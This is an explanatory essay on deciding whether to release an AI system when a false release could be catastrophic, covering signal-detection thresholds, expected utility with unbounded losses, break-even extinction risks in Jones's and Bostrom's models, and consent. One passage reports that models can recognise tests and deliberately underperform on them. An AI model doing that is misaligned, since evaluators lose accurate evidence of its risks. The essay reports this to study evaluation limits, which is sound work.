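# Deciding whether to release an AI system when one error is catastrophic and has no agreed numeric cost

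## The release decision and its two errors

A release decision is the choice to make an AI system available for use or hold it back. The developer usually makes this decision, but in some settings a regulator makes it or can overrule the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places such decisions in risk evaluation, the stage of risk management where an organisation compares its estimated risk with criteria it set beforehand. That comparison is routine for many products, but it becomes hard when one possible mistake is catastrophic and nobody can put an agreed number on how bad the catastrophe would be.

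In the simplest version of the decision, the decision-maker either releases or rejects a system that is either safe or harmful, where "harmful" means that it would cause a catastrophe once released. Someone also has to set the harm threshold, which separates outcomes counted as catastrophic from all others. Real systems vary in how dangerous they are, and a developer can also wait or release to a few users first, but the simple version is enough to show why the decision is difficult.

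| | The system is safe | The system is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The benefit arrives | False release: a catastrophe |
| Reject | False rejection: the benefit is lost | The system does no damage |

Both errors happen because tests are far from perfect, and tests are weakest for rare, catastrophic harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change anyone's opinion. If a model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and 520 prompts (the size of the public benchmark AdvBench) produce none, the odds that it has the higher rate fall only to 0.77 times their previous value. Someone who thought the higher rate was 50% likely should now think it about 43% likely. The same method works well for common harms: when the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve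 the odds. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The literature has no settled names for the two errors. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, starts from the hypothesis that an innovation is harmless, so wrongly stopping it is a type I error (false positive) and wrongly allowing it is a type II error (false negative). *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) follows the same convention for the earlier step of classifying systems as high-risk, where putting a harmless system in that class is a type I error. But Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, calls it a false positive when someone believes a safety scheme will work and it fails. Under Kaivanto's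 convention, trusting something dangerous in this way is a false negative. The terms "false release" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

### Why the errors are unequal

Engineers have long treated such errors unequally. *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) gives the example of a spacecraft circuit. Aerospace engineers would rather scrap a working circuit, which raises the budget, than fly a broken one, which puts the whole mission at risk.

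Worley makes the most general form of the argument for AI, applying it to alignment research, the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that acts in line with human interests. Worley expects AGI to bring either enormous benefit or existential catastrophe, with little in between. If researchers dismiss an alignment scheme that would have worked, they delay the benefit, a comparatively small loss, whereas trusting a scheme that fails may lead to catastrophe. All else equal, researchers should therefore accept more wrongly dismissed schemes in order to have fewer wrongly trusted ones.

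Making fewer mistakes of both kinds would also help, but Worley thinks that is hard to control because it depends on how error-prone individual researchers are. Worley finds it easier to adjust the trade-off between the two errors, and does this by choosing assumptions based on what happens if they turn out false. For example, if engineers build an AGI to settle conflicts between people's values by discovering moral facts, and there are no moral facts, the AGI may adopt an arbitrary rule and impose it on everyone. Worley recommends building an AGI that stays undecided about moral facts. It may take a slower route to the same goal, but its success does not depend on a belief that may be false.

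This argument supports more caution but doesn't establish how much is enough, which depends on what is lost by being cautious. If avoiding one false release is worth any number of false rejections, the best policy is to reject every system. Only the qualifier "all else equal" keeps Worley's premises from leading to that conclusion.

There is some reason to expect the same imbalance in failures short of extinction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harm from acting too late often multiplies, because a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure can spread into other safety-critical systems. It contrasts this with the burdens of acting early, such as extra guardrails after a worrying interim test, which often just add up. The contrast holds to the extent that the systems are interconnected, since a fault in an isolated product can't spread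 to other systems.

### Rejection carries risk too

In *Debate AI and the Decision to Release an AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Chris_Leong (2019) took it as obvious that releasing a misaligned AI is much worse than failing to release an aligned one. Chris_Leong proposed that two equally capable AIs debate whether humans should release one of them, with the developers fixing any flaw the debate reveals and then restarting it. The AI arguing for release gets shorter messages, to bias the outcome against release. Chris_Leong then had to loosen this handicap, since the opposing AI might always find some trick to talk people out of releasing. Chris_Leong acknowledged that both loosening the handicap and never releasing anything are risky.

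Commenters gave reasons for both more and less caution. Joe Collman pointed out that repeated testing and patching removes the bugs that the tests can detect, which are probably only some of the bugs, and that every bug found ought to lower confidence in the process that produced it. Donald Hobson disputed the asymmetry between the two errors. He wrote that they are equally bad if, when this AI is not released, the next one has an even chance of being harmful.

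That result assumes that a safe AI, once released, would protect the world against later harmful ones. Rejecting a safe AI then raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 50%, and releasing a harmful one raises it from 50% to 100%, so each mistake adds 50 percentage points. If a rival is certain to release a harmful system next week, releasing a harmful AI now adds no risk, so Hobson would release an AI with only a 1% chance of being safe.

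Chris_Leong answered that such certainty is rare and that a developer will usually have time for a few more tweaks. The proviso about protection is a bigger weakness, because a model that merely competes with the rival's model doesn't reduce the danger from it and adds its own. Hobson also objected that nobody releases an AI they believe to be harmful, so a developer who rushes to beat a reckless rival may look to that rival like the reckless one.

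Part of the objection still holds. A rival may release a similar system whatever this developer does, and rejection would then give up the benefit while preventing less harm than the table implies. Rejection can also weaken defences. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so if attackers already have something comparable, holding it back mostly hurts the defenders. Rejection therefore has its own probability of catastrophe, and it makes sense to compare that with the probability under release.

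### A running example

The same numerical example will illustrate every rule discussed later. A test gives each candidate system a score, and high scores count against release. Safe and harmful systems each have normally distributed scores (a bell curve) with variance 1, but the mean is 0 for safe systems and 2 for harmful ones. One candidate in a hundred is harmful.

The set-up, including the equal spreads, follows the signal detection model that Kaivanto applies to AI regulation. Kaivanto assumes equal spreads only for mathematical convenience. The test's discriminability is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which is 2 here. By Kaivanto's formula, a randomly chosen harmful system will outscore a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time.

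Because harmful systems are rare, even a system that scores 2, the average for harmful systems, has only about a 7% chance of being harmful. A score of 1, halfway between the means, is equally likely from either kind of system, so the chance stays at 1%. At a score of 0 the chance falls to roughly one in 730, and it never reaches zero, however low the score.

The decision-maker needs a release threshold, the score at which the decision switches from release to reject. In an example with 10,000 candidates, 100 of them harmful, a threshold of 1 releases about 16 harmful systems and rejects about 1,570 safe ones. Lowering the threshold to 0 releases only about 2 harmful systems but rejects 4,950 safe ones. The test results can't determine which threshold is better. A formula can pick one, but only after someone has done the harder work of assigning a cost to each error.

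### Numeric utilities and rankings

The usual way to combine costs with probabilities is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) breaks it into three components: a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for its value; a probability for each outcome; and a rule for putting them together, which is to multiply each utility by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. If *p* is the probability that the system is harmful, the two totals are:

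EU(release) = (1 − *p*) × u(safe system released) + *p* × u(false release)

EU(reject) = (1 − *p*) × u(false rejection) + *p* × u(harmful system rejected)

The decision depends on the four values of u, which must be numeric (or cardinal) utilities rather than an ordinal ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the difference with the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordinal ranking gives the order of the three holidays but not the distances between them. To find the distances, we can ask the person to imagine a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and to say what chance of Cardiff would make it exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If the answer is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero point and unit of a cardinal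 utility are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between distances are fixed.

Applying the same method to a release decision would mean finding the largest chance of catastrophe worth taking to get the benefit of a safe system. This assumes the continuity axiom, which implies that some nonzero chance, however small, is worth taking. Not everyone accepts that axiom.

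Expected utility gives meaningless results if one skips the lottery and puts numbers directly on the ranking. Suppose a safe release scores 2, either kind of rejection 1, and a false release 0. With *p* at 1%, releasing has an expected score of 1.98 and rejecting has 1, so releasing is better. If a false release scores −1,000 instead, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the expected score of releasing falls to −8.02 and rejecting is better. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking, so the ranking alone cannot support either answer.

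### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People who call the harm of a false release unbounded may mean any of three things, and whether a later argument works often depends on which one they mean.

The mildest meaning is that the harm is finite but nobody agrees on an upper limit. Kaivanto holds that this is normal for general-purpose models, because people can use them for almost anything and so nobody can credibly identify what either error would cost. Regulators' models still require a figure. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which adoption of a technology should be slower when the damages from a disaster are large, and observes that someone must have some sense of those damages in advance. A regulator's estimate could be too low or too high, and the paper asks what happens if a regulator dramatically overestimates the damages and delays AI for no good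 reason. Under this meaning, the expected utility calculation still works for any given figure. The disagreement is over which figure to use, and evidence or negotiation could narrow it.

A harm can also be unbounded because its *average* is infinite, even though every possible loss is finite. In the St. Petersburg game, for example, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice the one before and half as likely, so each adds $1 to the average. There are infinitely many possible prizes, so the average is infinite. If the prizes were losses instead, the average loss would be infinite.

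Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that something similar can happen with real disasters. Too few extreme events have occurred for us to know how likely they are. A probability distribution that reflects this uncertainty has a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of a loss shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. In Weitzman's model, the expected value of one extra unit of consumption then becomes infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Nordhaus stressed that this result holds only when fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion. Weitzman's solution was to assume a finite, "presumably very big" value for avoiding the risk of losing civilisation. This makes the analysis possible again, but its results depend critically on the value chosen, so people can still disagree about what that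 value should be.

The last meaning has little to do with size. Some people hold that no benefit can outweigh a particular harm, and somebody could take this view even of a harm whose death toll is known exactly. Kaivanto calls these commitments protected values and finds one in the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, which would block a risky activity "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto finds another among some champions of innovation, who hold that innovation must never be traded away. When both sides argue like this, they cannot discuss how much innovation to give up for a given reduction in harm.

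These meanings have different consequences in the running example. A regulator who lacks an agreed figure can try several and see whether the release threshold moves much. If the average loss from a false release is infinite and rejection is riskless, maximizing expected utility means rejecting at every score, because no score reduces the probability of harm to zero. If rejection also carries some chance of the same catastrophe, for instance through a rival's release, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't rank them. A regulator who thinks the harm is beyond any price can still decide in that case by choosing whichever option makes the catastrophe less likely.

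## Computing a threshold from expected costs

Once someone has assigned a cost to each error, they can find the best release threshold with a few lines of algebra. Kaivanto takes the method from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about distinguishing signals from noise.

Consider a single system with a known test score. If correct decisions cost nothing, the two options have these expected costs:

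Release: P(harmful) × cost of a false release

Reject: P(safe) × cost of a false rejection

Rejecting a system has a lower expected cost than releasing it when the odds of harm, P(harmful) / P(safe), are greater than the cost of a false rejection divided by the cost of a false release. If a false release is 1,000 times as costly as a false rejection, the decision-maker should reject any system whose odds of harm are greater than 1 to 1,000.

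The score changes these odds through Bayes' rule. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among harmful systems than among safe ones. At the threshold both options cost the same, and rearranging gives what Kaivanto calls the critical likelihood ratio:

critical likelihood ratio = (P(safe) / P(harmful)) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a false release)

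This formula uses the probabilities from before the test. The decision-maker rejects any system whose score has a likelihood ratio above the resulting threshold.

In Kaivanto's full version, each cost is the difference between the losses from two outcomes. The cost of a false release is the loss from releasing a harmful system minus the loss from rejecting that same system. A regulator who expects a rival to cause 40% of the damage even if the system is rejected should therefore count only the other 60%.

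When the scores follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on 0 for safe systems and on *d* for harmful ones, the likelihood ratio at a score of *x* is e^(*dx* − *d*²/2). Setting this equal to the critical value gives the release threshold:

*x*\* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln(critical likelihood ratio)

Here *d* is the test's discriminability, so *d*/2 is halfway between the two averages. The threshold is *d*/2 if both errors cost the same and half of all systems are harmful. It moves up if harmful systems are rarer and down if false releases cost more than the other error.

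### The running example at three cost ratios

In the running example, *d* is 2 and there are 99 safe systems for every harmful one. If a false release costs *R* times as much as a false rejection, the threshold is 1 + ½ ln(99/*R*).

| Cost of a false release, relative to a false rejection | Release threshold | Chance of harm at the threshold | Safe systems rejected | Harmful systems released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
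| 1 | 3.30 | 50% | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | 0.1% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | −3.61 | 1 in a million | 99.98% | 1 in 100 million |

With equal costs, the best rule releases nine in ten harmful systems, because harmful systems are so rare in this example that a system must score 3.30 before it is as likely to be harmful as safe. Each thousandfold increase in the cost ratio lowers the threshold by 3.45 points, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

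We can measure the test's value in each row by the cost it saves across 10,000 candidates, counting one false rejection as one unit. With equal costs, releasing everything untested would cost 100 units, and using the test reduces this to 95. At a ratio of 1,000, rejecting everything would cost 9,900 units, and the test saves almost 2,800 of them. At a ratio of a million, the test saves about half a unit, because it lets one or two safe systems through but the tiny remaining chance of a false release cancels most of that gain.

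The results depend on whose costs go into the formula. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers in which AI helps clinicians find cancer on medical images. If only the results of the diagnoses count, the expected utility is 0.40 with the AI and 0.18 without it. But a missed cancer may hurt the clinic more if a review finds that the clinician would have caught it unaided, since a malpractice suit could follow. Including these extra costs, and some smaller benefits from publicised successes, lowers the clinic's expected utility from using the AI to about 0.15. The clinic then does better without the AI, even though diagnoses are worse without it.

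Some people use finite estimates of harm to decide whether to release the most advanced models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates how much harm from cyberattacks a model would add under different kinds of access, and compares this with an acceptable range. As of June 2026, it puts the added harm from public access to the most advanced models above that range, and finds that only internal company use is clearly below it. Its dollar figures are illustrative and rest on assumed scenarios that still need to be replaced with historical data and audits of safeguards.

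### What happens as the cost grows

As *R* grows without limit, the critical likelihood ratio falls to zero and the release threshold goes to minus infinity. Every possible score is then too high, so no evidence can justify release and there is no reason to run the test. Kaivanto calls this a corner solution. At the opposite corner, false rejections are so harmful that the regulator should release everything. Between the two corners, Kaivanto recommends that regulators wait and monitor.

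A large but finite cost is enough to make a rule reject almost every system, whatever the test shows. Kaivanto plots the share of harmful systems that a rule rejects against the share of safe systems it rejects. A rule that rejects every system sits at the corner of this plot, where both shares are 100%. In one illustration, Kaivanto counts a rule as close enough to the corner if it lies within 0.004 of it. The running example meets this criterion when a false release costs about 150,000 times as much as a false rejection.

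With a more discriminating test, this happens only at a higher ratio. If *d* were 4 instead of 2, the ratio would have to reach about 12 billion before the rule came equally close to the corner. At a ratio of a million, the better test would reject 62% of safe systems instead of nearly all, and would still release only about one harmful system in 120,000. The *d* needed to avoid rejecting more than half of all safe systems grows slowly with the ratio. It is at least about 2.2 at a ratio of a thousand, 4.3 at a million and 6.8 at a trillion.

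At the other extreme, a test with a *d* of zero can't tell safe systems from harmful ones. The regulator should then release everything if *R* is below 99 and reject everything if it is above. Kaivanto thinks this could explain some political polarisation, because people who don't trust the science of AI risk treat its tests as worthless, so even a small disagreement about costs can lead one group to demand a ban and another to demand no restrictions.

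Bell curves also make testing look more powerful than it usually is, because they allow a low enough score to provide any amount of evidence for safety. On a real benchmark with a given testing budget, a single result can shift the odds only so far, a limit Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. Suppose the harmful systems in the running example fail on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe ones on one in 2,000, as in Kaur's calculation. Before testing, release has the lower expected cost if *R* is below 99. The best possible result on Kaur's 520-prompt benchmark, no harmful answers, raises that figure only to about 128. So if a false release is 1,000 times as costly as a false rejection, no result on this benchmark can justify release. If the harmful systems instead fail about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts and the safe ones half as often, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers would only double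 the figure to about 198.

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to strengthen the evidence for release. Kaur considers a hypothetical attack that succeeds 90% of the time against harmful models and 10% of the time against safe ones. Each failed attack divides the odds that the model is harmful by nine, so five independent failures would be enough to justify release at a cost ratio of a million. But independence is a strong assumption. Kaur points out that models can recognise some tests and deliberately underperform on them, and a model that does this once may do it all five times.

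Kaivanto requires both error costs to be finite. People with protected values may insist on an infinite cost, but that breaks the continuity axiom. In the running example, a regulator with a cost ratio of a trillion would reject practically every system today but could change course if someone invented a much better test, while a regulator with an infinite cost could never change course. Kaivanto admits that opposing interest groups will dispute every number in the formula, and that protected values give clear answers within each group.

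### When every option carries some risk

The threshold goes to minus infinity only if rejection is safe. Suppose instead that rejecting a safe system raises the chance of the same catastrophe by one in 10,000, perhaps because it would have helped people defend themselves. False rejections then become costlier as the catastrophe gets worse, so the cost ratio approaches 10,000 but never exceeds it, and the release threshold approaches about −1.31. The regulator still releases roughly one safe system in ten, however large the finite cost of the catastrophe.

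If the cost is infinite, both errors are infinitely costly and the ratio between them is undefined. The same problem arises in Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should commit to believing in God, since an infinite reward has infinite expected value at any probability above zero. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, replies that many other strategies have the same expected value. Someone could toss a coin and commit only if it lands heads, and half of infinity is still infinity. Someone who ignores the question might also come to believe later. Every action has some chance of leading to the reward, so all actions have the same expected value.

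An infinite loss leaves release and rejection tied, because even a one-in-a-billion chance that a thief will steal a rejected system, or that a successor will reverse the decision, gives rejection the same infinite expected loss as releasing a system that is certain to be harmful. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) calls the incompatibility between infinite utilities and expected utility maximisation one of the two most compelling recent objections to Pascal's wager.

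The regulator can break the tie by choosing the option that makes the catastrophe less likely. Hájek finds the matching rule for the wager plausible at first sight but notes that it adds a principle to expected utility theory. Another way is to use a number system in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole. Hájek uses John Conway's surreal numbers to restore the differences between the options. Either method lets the regulator prefer a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe to a certain one. But if only one option carries any risk of the infinite loss, no finite benefit can outweigh that risk, so neither method helps a regulator who wants to accept some risk in exchange for some benefit.

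### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The problem can also arise when every possible loss is finite, as in Weitzman's climate model. Weitzman calls the underlying result the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman's two-period model calculates how much consumption people today should give up to provide one extra unit about two centuries from now. The amount depends on how poor people will be then, because extra consumption is worth more to people who have little. With a typical risk aversion coefficient of 2, halving future consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

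The model uses the logarithm of consumption. If this follows a bell curve whose width is known, very low consumption is so unlikely that the average value of the extra unit is finite. In practice, scientists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for every width the data leave possible turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fat tails. Toward very low consumption, the probability now falls as a power of the distance from the middle, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average stays infinite for any finite amount of data.

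This result assumes that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that no limit on the damage is known in advance. It also assumes a starting belief about the unknown width in which the probability of very large widths falls only as a power of their size. Weitzman acknowledges that a starting belief that falls off faster would give a finite answer, but the size of that answer would depend heavily on the belief. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics.

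The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, attacks these assumptions by imagining an asteroid that might destroy the Earth and that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of impact is one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks this is unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

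Nordhaus also tried to measure how fat the tail is. In a simplified version of the model, the expected value of extra consumption is infinite only if the coefficient of risk aversion is at least 1 plus *k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Nordhaus estimated *k* from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimates were about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. If *k* is 3, the coefficient would have to be at least 4 for the expected value to be infinite, and Nordhaus considers that higher than people normally show.

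Nordhaus's estimates are good evidence about wars and economic collapses, but weak evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe. The countries in his data could trade with the outside world and receive aid from it, which nobody could do after a global collapse. His estimates also come from a finite record, and Weitzman's central claim is that such a record can't settle how likely the worst outcomes are.

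Nordhaus also objects that the dismal theorem contains no policy choice, and this objection matters more for release decisions. The theorem shows that the expected loss from a hazard can be infinite, but that doesn't tell anyone what to do unless some action changes the loss. For example, if nobody can stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much we spend on asteroid defence. Similarly, a developer has to ask how much releasing a system changes the chance of the worst outcomes, not just whether they are possible.

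Nordhaus suggests a practical check, which he illustrates with building codes for earthquakes. Planners could first prepare for a once-in-100-years earthquake, then for a once-in-1,000-years earthquake, and so on. If the best distance between buildings and the fault soon stops changing, the extreme cases don't matter much, but if it keeps growing, there is no best policy. In the running example, the release threshold keeps falling as the assumed catastrophe gets worse when rejection is riskless, but it levels off when rejection carries a one-in-10,000 risk of its own.

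Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case that meets the theorem's conditions, but he recommended watching for one and mentioned "robotic enslavement" as an exotic possibility. Weitzman had put "runaway computer systems" on a similar list, though he worried more about climate change.

### Putting a limit on the loss

The simplest reply to all of these problems is to deny that the loss can be unlimited. If no loss can exceed some finite limit, the expected loss can't exceed it either. There are two ways to get such a limit, and they have different drawbacks.

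One option is to use a bounded utility function, which levels off as outcomes get worse. Suppose the worst possible utility loss is 1 and a disaster that kills a billion people already counts as 0.9. Human extinction can then be only slightly worse than a billion deaths. A decision-maker with this function would prefer a 10% chance of extinction (an expected loss of 0.1) to an 11.2% chance of a billion deaths (about 0.101). In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that a broader group of "timid" approaches, which give up very large potential gains to avoid slightly worse odds, tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. But they also find serious problems with allowing unbounded payoffs, including versions of Pascal's wager and the St. Petersburg game.

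The other way is to argue that the world limits how large the loss can be. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, objects to Weitzman that humans are "a finite species living on a finite planet", so nothing that happens here can be infinitely bad. This avoids the strange comparison between extinction and a billion deaths, since each death can count as much as the last. If Broome is right, the formula always gives a release threshold.

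Even with a finite limit, Weitzman's own solution has the problem that its results depend on the value chosen for civilisation. Weitzman expresses that value per person, as a multiple of present consumption. If the multiple is 1,000 and the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life is 0.5%, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to prevent it. The same equations give about 33% for a multiple of 100 and 98% for 10,000.

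Broome agrees that the size of the loss is the difficult part and considers it a moral question. Climate change will probably kill tens of millions of people even without a catastrophe. A 1% chance of killing billions also amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths, so the deaths in a catastrophe do not obviously dominate the decision. But by Broome's conservative estimate, extinction within the next few thousand years would also prevent tens of trillions of people from ever existing. Many people think adding people to the world is neither good nor bad, and on that view these missing lives do not add to the loss. If they do count, the cost of extinction is at least a thousand times higher. In the running example, raising the cost of a false release from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times that of a false rejection moves the release threshold from −0.16 to −3.61 and raises the share of safe systems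 that the regulator rejects from 56% to 99.98%.

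## How far numeric estimates for advanced AI disagree

Several authors have calculated the largest risk of human extinction worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI. Going ahead has higher expected utility than holding back only if the actual risk is below this break-even level. The authors' answers range from about 2% to just short of 100%, mostly because they value outcomes differently. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is has little effect, because the calculation doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk.

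### Weighing consumption against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. In his first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, but each year of use also carries a fixed chance that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to use AI. Jones tries annual risks of 1% and 2%, and calls both figures "completely made up".

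Being dead has a utility of zero in this model. Living with consumption *c* has a utility of:

u(*c*) = ū + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln *c* if γ is 1

Here γ is the coefficient of risk aversion, as in Weitzman's climate model, which controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones chooses the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, based on typical US figures of $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

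If γ is greater than 1, utility can approach ū but never exceed it. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. People today have 6 of the 7 possible units, so even infinite consumption would add only one more. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no upper limit. The limit ū applies to the benefit of AI, whereas the bounded utility functions discussed earlier limited the loss.

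Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, society should stop when that value has risen from 6 to 10. If γ is 1, reaching 10 takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, it takes only 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, society should never start, for either γ.

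Jones then extends the model to a single decision about whether to adopt AI, with all the risk arriving at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. In the most extreme version, successful AI immediately makes consumption infinite. For γ = 2, the break-even risk takes three steps to calculate:

1. Jones's discount rate and death rate together make each year's utility count for 2% less than the year before. With infinite consumption, utility is always 7, so its total value is 7 / 0.02 = 350.
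2. Without AI, utility starts one unit below the maximum. Growth shrinks this gap by 2% a year and discounting shrinks its importance by another 2%, so the total shortfall is 1 / 0.04 = 25. That leaves 325.
3. Adopting AI is better if (1 − risk) × 350 is more than 325, which means a risk below 25/350, or 7.1%.

If γ is 3, the break-even risk is 2.6%. If AI only raises growth to 10% a year, the break-even risk is not much lower, at 4.9% for a γ of 2 and 1.9% for a γ of 3. But if γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that economists usually assume a γ above 1.

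The choice of γ matters a great deal, and there is little evidence to guide it at this scale. All of Jones's utility functions match the same estimate of what a year of life is worth today, so we can't use that estimate to choose between them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same family of functions and warns that they rest on the large assumption that a typical person's willingness to shift consumption between years also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

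### Adding longer lives

AI might also help people live longer. If it halves the death rate as well as making consumption infinite, Jones's break-even risk for a γ of 2 rises from 7.1% to 30%. The upper limit on utility applies to how good each year of life can be, so it doesn't limit the gain from extra years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines when people should launch superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than they are. The main benefit in the paper is longer life. Bostrom counts only the welfare of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, launching superintelligence resembles risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die if nothing changes.

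Bostrom's simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. People now have about 40 years left on average. If medicine developed by a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

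(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be 98.6%. The break-even risk depends heavily on the gain in lifespan. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers a gain of only 20 years, for which it is 33%.

Discounting also makes a large difference. Bostrom's discount rate of 3% a year lowers the break-even risk in the original 1,400-year case to about 44%, because most of the extra years are far in the future. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less than the last, and observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

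Under the model's assumptions, 97% is the risk at which launching stops increasing life expectancy. Bostrom does not conclude that a risk this high is acceptable, and states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Even under those assumptions, waiting may be better than launching now or never launching. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best plan without discounting is to wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%.

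### Counting future generations

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and including them can change the answer completely. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in the simple model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model therefore assigns the same value to a launch with a 97% chance of extinction as to one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. But in the second case the survivors could have descendants, so anyone who wants humanity to continue should prefer it. Jones's model has the same feature. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as different, which could justify a lower break-even risk.

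For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, longer lives for present people don't count as a benefit. If a safe superintelligence would remove every other threat, and the only alternative is never to launch, the break-even risk equals the chance that humanity would die out without it. Someone should therefore accept a risk of up to 2% if they put that chance at 2%, or up to 50% if they put it at 50%. Delay also does much less harm on this view. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Binder warned that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always make extinction less likely.

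However, giving the future more weight can favour risk as well as caution. When Jones discounts the future less, the break-even risk for infinite consumption and a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and with no discounting it falls to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. Future generations would also live longer, and because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, the population would grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a constant number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. These results depend on counting additional people as a benefit, which many people reject, as the earlier discussion of Broome explained.

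### Risking other people's lives

A favourable gamble may still be wrong to impose on people who haven't agreed to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with the position of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5.

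Häggström thinks three differences between the cases each give Altman more reason for restraint than the taxi driver. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe from a new model, far more lives are at stake, and the driver at least asked the passengers.

The scale of the stakes is a weaker argument against taking the risk than it looks, because the possible benefits are larger too. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death means losing about 146 days on average, which is far too much to give up for five minutes. In Bostrom's model, accepting the same chance of death brings more than a thousand extra years. The lack of permission is a better objection because it applies even when the odds are good, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent for an operation that would probably lengthen the patient's life.

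But Häggström doesn't think medical consent can simply be extended to everyone on Earth. Giving each person a veto would block every project that affects many people, but without one some people would bear the risk against their will. Häggström instead asks for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's 2026 reply to Bostrom, suggests consent from a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. Häggström also guessed that most people would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

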